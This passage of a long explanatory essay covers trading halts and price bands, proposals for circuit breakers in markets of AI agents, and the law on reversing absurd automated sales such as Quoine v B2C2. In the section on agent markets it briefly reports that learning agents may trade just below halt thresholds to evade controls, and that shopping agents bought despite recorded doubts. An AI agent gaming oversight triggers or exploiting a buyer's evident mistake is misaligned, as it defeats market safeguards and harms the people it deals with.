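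Like other limits that move with the price, the band catches jumps but not steady climbs. If a share rises by 1% every minute, its five-minute average stays about 2.5% below the current price. The reference price can lag by about another 1%, but the share would still be inside a 5% band and could rise 82% in an hour without a halt.

### 24 August 2015

The system's hardest test came on a Monday morning when markets were already falling sharply. American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each. The other 80% of such products had none.

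A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning they couldn't see what many of the holdings were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after the 9:30 start, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's summary. Orders to buy or sell funds near the current price were more than 90% below their usual level. There were four times as many market orders as on an average day, according to another Hedge Fund Alpha article.

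Missing prices can't explain all the swings, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq's largest companies also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. The SEC gave no single cause in its report.

A separate circuit breaker for the whole market stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. It never fired, because the official index fell only 5.2%. But for shares that hadn't opened in New York, the index still used Friday's closing prices, which were three days old. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings, valued at live prices, fell 8%, so the old prices were at least partly why the breaker didn't fire.

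The halts didn't protect everyone who had left orders in advance. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had left orders to sell if prices fell 15%, but the sales went through at losses of about 30%. ICI, the American fund industry's trade association, concluded that the halts had worked but the procedures for restarting trading had not. ICI has an interest in blaming exchanges rather than funds, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed with it about the trading rules.

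### What later studies found

Many halts in those years came from a bad starting price. If a share didn't trade in the opening auction, the system took the midpoint between the best bid and offer as its first reference price. For a quiet fund worth $20, an opening bid of $10 and an offer of $50 would give a reference price of $30. Even with a double-width band of 20%, from $24 to $36, the correct price would count as an error. The correction, which an SEC document dates to 18 July 2016, generally used the previous day's closing price instead and did not widen the bands. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that halts fell by more than 75% after this change.

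The evidence that bands prevent bad trades is weaker than their design suggests. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a rough measure of mistaken ones and found that bands did not reduce them overall compared with the simpler circuit breakers of 2010. They also found that prices usually returned to their earlier range after a pause, so bands did stop trading during many temporary gaps in the market.

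Economists disagree about whether trading pauses make prices steadier afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied Nasdaq shares and concluded that pauses help traders find a reasonable price during the break but make prices less stable afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced later volatility, especially for shares that trade less often. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling.

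Kasahara and Yamada probably had the better comparison. Hautsch and Horvath compared shares that were paused with shares that made similar price moves before the rules existed, and markets may have changed in other ways since then. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so a ¥30 limit is 2.7% of a ¥1,100 share but only 2.1% of a ¥1,400 share. Kasahara and Yamada could therefore compare shares for which the same percentage move was more or less likely to cause a pause. But most of the Tokyo pauses happened at the morning opening and lasted about three minutes, so the results may not apply to a crash at midday.

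A halt can also change behaviour before it begins, because traders who fear being unable to sell later have a reason to sell now. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that volatility rises sharply as a market approaches the point where all trading would stop, which makes a halt more likely.

### A halt that attracted buyers

On 3 June 2024, a technical fault made Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appear to fall from about $622,000 to $185, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them for nearly two hours. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) reports that many small investors sent market orders during the halt, presumably hoping to pay $185. Trading reopened at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the price peaked at $741,971, where some of those orders were filled.

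The 10% band didn't stop this because its reference price rose with the trades. If the band had stayed around the reopening price, nobody could have paid more than $712,800. The exchanges cancelled the trades at or below $603,718.30, as Fortune (2024) reports, but said they had no power to cancel the expensive ones, which had taken place inside the band.

Galik was hardly neutral, since he runs Interactive Brokers, which had asked for those trades to be cancelled, but his proposed remedy is sensible. After a fault, the exchange would set a fair price based on the last orderly trade, give it substantial weight when trading reopened, and reduce that weight to zero over five to ten minutes.

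The price-band system may also have helped cause the episode. Its operator reported a problem with the bands that might have come from new software. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) puts the number of mistakenly halted stocks at about 40.

### Could shops use price bands?

A five-minute average needs trades every few minutes, but an out-of-print textbook may not sell for months. A marketplace could use a longer period, or prices from several shops, but it would have to decide which offers are comparable, since a used copy, a new copy and a pack of three need different reference prices. The system works best for popular goods with barcodes and frequent sales, such as headphones, and worst for obscure goods, whose prices a buyer is least likely to know.

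No single company can halt trading in a product everywhere, either. Amazon can freeze a listing on its own site, but the seller can move the product to eBay, as the seller of the £4 product did. The American price bands apply on every stock exchange, whereas the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns in 2010 applied only on that exchange.

A pause in share trading also gives other people a chance to compete. In Tokyo, traders could see the imbalance during a pause and sent orders in the opposite direction, which pushed the price back. If Amazon paused sales of a textbook that only two people owned, no third seller would appear with a cheaper copy, so the pause would be useful only if somebody checked the price. Amazon would also have to freeze the prices, because repricers respond to listed prices and the two programs could keep raising them while sales were paused.

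### Proposals for markets of AI agents

Several recent works suggest circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that such markets could become even more complex than current ones, and that regulating complexity may reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure. The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would monitor for signs such as high volatility or a rapid increase in transactions between agents. They would start with small measures, such as higher transaction costs or a limit on how often certain agents can act, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Each halt would be analyzed before normal activity resumed.

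Reid and colleagues apply the idea to shopping. In their example, one seller cuts its price slightly and many buying agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. They propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase, and marketplace-wide monitoring that can slow or pause trading. The operator of a shared marketplace could do both, but it is unclear who would do so on the open internet, where no one is in charge.

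They propose looking for synchronised price changes as a defence against collusion, and the same check might also catch spirals. A marketplace that records every price change could do what Eisen did by hand and look for two sellers whose prices keep rising by the same ratios. It would not need to know what the book was worth. There seems to be no public test of this. The check would miss sellers whose pricing rules vary from day to day, and it could flag two honest sellers whose costs were rising together.

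Designers would also need to choose triggers that agents can't easily avoid. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that learning agents may trade just below a threshold or exploit what usually happens after a halt. It suggests monitoring order flow and signs of coordination as well as prices. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a pilot simulation, in which rational agents produced the most volatile prices but not the longest-lasting stress. A halt based on volatility alone would have stopped them even though they were adjusting sensibly to new information. The paper also notes that cryptocurrency exchanges largely lack the single-stock circuit breakers that American share markets have.

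Researchers have tested some of these controls in simulation, but only for share trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models reacted to news, then put hundreds of agents that behaved the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The American five-minute pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, possibly because it requires the price to stay at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, and the agents all sent their orders within a single decision cycle.

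Two other controls did remove the crashes. One froze the agents' orders without waiting for a language model to decide, and the other enforced a maximum loss from outside the model. But Wang and Saxena found no such freeze described in any of 15 published designs for AI traders, and no loss limit enforced outside the model in any of the seven with public code.

An equivalent for shoppers would be a price ceiling that the agent can't change and a way to stop its payments immediately. The simulation offers some support for building both, but its results may not fully apply to repricing spirals, because shares can crash when many owners sell at once, while a textbook spiral needs only two repricers.

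Regulators' public comments in 2026 have mostly been about financial markets too. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, on topics including herding and correlated decisions. Reid and colleagues wrote for a government department that also deals with ordinary commerce, but their report recommends no policy.

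## Can an absurd sale between two programs be undone?

A buyer or seller can undo an absurd sale between two programs if the contract or consumer law gives them a right to cancel, which allows people to step in after the purchase. Without that right, they usually have to argue that the sale was a mistake, which is difficult when no person knew about the sale as it happened. In the best-known case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld 13 trades made at about 250 times the market rate.

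### Thirteen trades around midnight

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market making on it. A program called the Quoter set Quoine's prices using data from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several important systems but forgot to update the Quoter, so the program lost its price feed and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because the notification for such failures was off.

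Over the next six days the remaining orders gradually ran out. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software kept checking whether they could afford to buy it back at the prices on offer. With so few orders left, it calculated that they might not be able to, and automatically closed their positions using market orders to buy ether.

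The best offer left came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, knew that the exchange might one day have too few orders for the program to calculate a price, so he had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

Around midnight on 19 April, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. The ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange did not check whether its customers could pay, so it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had 13.5. As in the flash crash of 2010, a market order was matched with an offer at a price where nobody expected to trade.

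At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine's chief technical officer, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the cancellation broke the contract

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine argued that this applied only to its customers, but the judges found no such exception in the wording.

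Quoine also pointed to a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which said it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". All five judges agreed that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that it changed their terms. The majority added that it would not have helped Quoine anyway, because they read it as covering prices that differed from what a user had intended, and both programs had done what their designers intended. They refused to treat it as a general power to cancel other people's trades for being unreasonable.

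A marketplace can avoid this problem by writing a clear right to cancel into its terms and telling users about it, as American stock exchanges had done before the flash crash.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, if one side is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knows it, there is no contract. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

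The first version works well against people who knowingly take advantage of a pricing mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), the buyers lost because they knew the price was wrong. English law has a similar rule, which might have helped sellers in 2014 against customers who joked online about their penny orders.

Quoine's defence failed for two reasons. First, the majority decided that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Pulsar had believed that it would always trade near the market price, but this was an assumption about how the exchange would work. The judges compared the dispute to an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's new oats, thinking they were old. A buyer who is wrong only about the circumstances of a deal is usually still bound by it.

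The judges also found that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Since no person knew of the trades as they happened, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace the price back to a decision by Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake.

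The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened in the market. He had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

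The majority would also have counted anything Boonen learned between writing the program and the trades. A trader who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it can't rely on having been unaware of it months earlier. But Boonen's email showed only what he knew the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority thought this artificial because both sides had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review them. The result also has some merit, since the loss fell on Quoine, which had started the trouble by forgetting an update.

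Strangely, the same reasoning could have given bordeebook a good argument for keeping the money if an automated buyer had paid $23,698,655.93 for the fly textbook. Whoever set the markup at 27% was presumably thinking of ordinary prices, and may never have imagined one that only a mistaken buyer would accept. The argument would be much weaker if someone at bordeebook had seen the price and left it up in the hope that a program would mistakenly pay it. Deliberately refusing to check prices would not help, because the law treats wilful blindness as knowledge, but simply not paying attention might.

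### The dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term in the strict sense. But he thought the court should still have been able to set the trades aside under equity, the more flexible branch of the law. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned what had happened could only have thought what Boonen wrote in his email at 6:15.

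Lord Mance objected that someone in Quoine's position could almost never meet the majority's test. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or believe that every conceivable trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. The second option judges the price without considering the market on the night of the trade. When people negotiate, they use their knowledge of the market to recognise a slip, such as a price quoted per pound instead of per piece. Lord Mance saw no reason to ignore that knowledge just because two computers had made the deal, since in his view computers only carry out work for people.

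He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case. Most mistakes involve some carelessness, and the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter. Quoine could have written better terms, but the law of mistake exists largely to help people who failed to do so. He thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it as an error, if returning it would harm nobody. In an English case in 2004, he had ruled against a car buyer who insisted on keeping a valuable number plate that the seller had left on the car by mistake.

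The best argument against this view is that traders need to know whether a deal is final. If a court can review prices afterwards, a trader who sells at three times the usual rate may have to wait for a judge to decide whether the mistake was obvious. But the dissent is more convincing when the price is 250 times the market rate, in a currency that trades constantly on many exchanges, because there is little doubt that such a price is a mistake. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to an out-of-print book at $900, because a reasonable bookseller might not know whether that price was a mistake.

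### When nobody chose the price

The majority's method traces a price back to a person's decision. When an AI shopping agent makes the purchase, there may be no such decision. One company trained the model, another may have written its instructions, and the user asked for a textbook, but none of them decided that the agent should pay $300 for it. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, but he didn't have to say how.

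The majority's reasoning depends more on whether somebody chose the program's behaviour, as Boonen did when he typed in the number 10, than on whether the program is deterministic. Determinism may not be the best test, because a language model can be set up to give the same answer to the same question every time, and its makers would still struggle to predict what it would pay.

AI agents could also create a kind of evidence that B2C2's program never did. Some of the shopping agents that Shimizu and colleagues tested recorded doubts about a product and bought it anyway. A seller's agent might note that a buyer has probably made a mistake and still take the payment. If a human sales assistant did this, a court might well treat the shop as knowing about the mistake. It isn't settled whether an agent's note would count too. Lord Mance's test makes that question largely unnecessary, because it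 depends on what a reasonable person would have thought.

### Model rules for automated contracts

In July 2024, the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. The published text and official guide expressly cover non-deterministic systems (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law treats a system's actions as those of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Somebody whose agent buys a $900 textbook therefore can't get out of the contract by saying that the agent did it, although they may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

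An optional article softens this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The person whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

This looks promising for a buyer whose program pays $23.7 million for a book. The first condition is easy to meet, and any bookseller who saw the order would know something had gone wrong. But if the seller's program accepted the order at 3 am, while the seller was asleep, a court would still have to decide what the seller "could reasonably be expected to have known". The drafters considered but left out a rule on how to judge a party's state of mind when a system acts alone, so judges would face the question that divided the court in Singapore. The article would do little for someone who paid $60 for a $30 book,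 because the seller would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission's options for dealing with AI-driven contracts included incorporating the UN's model law and issuing recommendations or voluntary contract terms. The Commission expected an outside study in 2026 to guide its decision.

Businesses can address such sales in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), offers terms that two firms could add to a contract or a marketplace could impose on its business users. The European Law Institute, which is developing the terms with UNCITRAL, has not yet approved the draft. The draft gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the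 choice among them matters a great deal for prices.

Suppose two firms have a contract that lets their agents trade books at up to $500 each. The buyer has given its own agent a limit of $200, and the book being sold normally costs $30.

| Definition of an unexpected outcome | Agent pays $199 | Agent pays $450 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits in the contract | No | No |
| Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably | Yes |
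| Outside the limits or objectives the user set | No, unless a fair price was an objective | Yes |

The first definition is the most predictable, but it protects a buyer only if the contract contains a sensible limit. The second can catch an absurd price that no limit would have stopped, but it leads to more arguments about what was reasonable. Sellers might object to the third because they may have had no way of knowing about the buyer's private limit.

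### Errors under American law

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal research site Trellis, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" the agents' actions. So a sale between a repricer and a shopping agent can be binding even if nobody saw it.

The Act also has a rule on errors, but it was written for mistakes made by people. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's program can avoid the consequences if the program gave no chance to correct it. They must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule could protect a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a page with no confirmation step. When programs act on both sides, the Act generally leaves mistakes to the contract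 and the ordinary law of mistake.

American contract law may favor the buyer more than the majority in Singapore did. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, a party can undo a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake seriously affects the bargain and the party did not accept the risk. In addition, enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A buyer who paid 250 times the market rate could make a respectable case. The seller would probably reply that anyone who lets a program buy at any price has accepted the risk.

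### Cancelling without proving a mistake

Consumers in the European Union and Britain often have a much simpler remedy, because they can generally cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. There are exceptions, such as goods made to order, and the buyer may have to pay for return postage. The cancellation period is far longer than the 24 hours that Amazon's Auto Buy reportedly allows before shipping. Cancellation is also one of the few remedies that work for a moderately inflated price, because the buyer doesn't have to show that $60 was a mistake. But the user still has to notice the price in time, and a business buying a spare part does not have the same right.

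The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, although many shops accept returns voluntarily. American credit card holders can dispute billing errors under the Fair Credit Billing Act, usually within 60 days of the statement. Such errors include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts and goods that never arrived. A charge at a price that the shop displayed and the buyer's agent accepted is not obviously any of these.

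The user might argue that the charge was unauthorised because the agent had no permission to pay so much. That argument would be strong if the user had signed a $200 limit under AP2 and the agent had somehow paid $2,000, since the signed records would show both figures. Without a signed limit, the argument would be weak.

Companies haven't agreed who should pay in such cases. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports that Courtney Robinson, of the finance company Akoya, called liability "wide open" at a panel in June. She said firms were negotiating it case by case, with no standard for purchases that a user didn't intend. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would complain to Gap and expect a refund, regardless of the terms and conditions.

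He would quite possibly get one, because a large chain wants to keep its customers. A bookseller with a single copy of a book has less reason to be generous, and may already have spent the money. Another panellist, Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, expected merchants to keep bearing the risk of fraud, as they do in most online sales. But a repricing spiral need not involve fraud, so we can't infer from that practice who would bear the loss.

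### A duty to use less gullible software

The law could also put pressure on sellers whose programs produce absurd prices. In *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, Schwartz (2026) proposes a duty of care for users of pricing software that blindly follows competitors. Using the fly textbook as an example, he argues that a person would not match a rival's increase from $100 to $23 million, so a seller who replaces that person with a program should have to make up for the lost common sense.

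Schwartz's main concern, however, is that simple programs can keep prices above the competitive level without anyone intending it. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement or some anticompetitive intent, and a small seller who ticks "match the lowest price" has neither. Schwartz compares gullible software to software that is easy to hack, for which several proposals would make developers liable for unreasonable weaknesses. He thinks Congress would probably have to create such a duty, perhaps by amending the law that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The commission could then pursue the suppliers of repricers rather than thousands of small shops.

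Schwartz answers three objections. The duty might discourage small sellers from using repricers, but he expects marketplaces to supply better ones because they earn money from sales. It might also push sellers towards a few shared suppliers, whose similar programs could collude more easily, but he thinks the market is already concentrated. Finally, "gullible" might be too vague a term, so he suggests ways to test for it. The simplest is whether a program that reacts to competitors also checks for deadweight loss, meaning worthwhile sales that don't happen because the price is too high. By his account, nearly all the repricing rules now on Amazon and Walmart would fail this test.

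That test doesn't fit spirals very well. A repricer with a sensible maximum price can't take part in a runaway spiral for long, but it could still fail the test because a fixed maximum doesn't respond to lost sales. A program that makes small daily cuts when nothing sells might pass, though such cuts would not have stopped the fly textbook's price from climbing. A rule requiring price ceilings would be cruder but more useful here. The duty would give sellers a reason to prevent an absurd sale, but it wouldn't undo one, so a buyer who had already overpaid would still need a refund.

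### What reversal cannot repair

A seller with a clear right to reverse a sale may still be too late if the buyer has resold the goods. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had resold just under a third of the bitcoin, or about 1,000, to buyers on nine other exchanges who had done nothing wrong. B2C2 could in principle have bought replacements, but a seller whose only copy of a book has been resold can't get it back so easily.

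Lord Mance didn't want to treat such contracts as void from the start, because a program might resell the goods before any person discovered the mistake. He preferred a flexible remedy that would let a court refuse to cancel the first sale if an innocent buyer had since paid a normal price for the goods. In Quoine's case, nobody argued that the resales prevented cancellation.

Prices can also change before a court rules. By the time of the trial, bitcoin had risen so much that ordering Quoine to hand over the coins would have caused it substantial hardship, so the judge refused. B2C2 was entitled to damages instead, and the court left the amount for later. The appeal judgment came almost three years after the trades. More than 3,000 bitcoin were at stake, which made the case worth fighting, but someone who had overpaid by $60 for a book would not hire a lawyer to recover it.

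Recovering posted goods is harder than reversing entries in an exchange's database. Sellers in the 2014 penny sale lost stock because it left the warehouse before anyone could cancel the orders. Even with the law on their side, sellers have to find the customer, persuade them to cooperate and pay for the return, and they may get back an opened box. Buyers can also have trouble undoing a sale. The factory that paid £2,000 for an urgent £50 part has probably fitted it by the time anyone questions the price, so it can't return the part as new, and it has already had the benefit of a working machine.

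Resellers face a further risk, because cancelling their sale to a shopper doesn't cancel their own purchase of the item. Suppose a shopper's agent pays a reseller $900 for a textbook worth $100. The reseller owns no copy, so its program immediately buys one from another bookseller for $708, which leaves the same 27% markup that bordeebook used. The shopper lives in Germany and returns the book within 14 days. The reseller must refund the $900, but as a business it has no similar right against the bookseller. If it resells the book for $100, it loses $608 of the $708 it paid.
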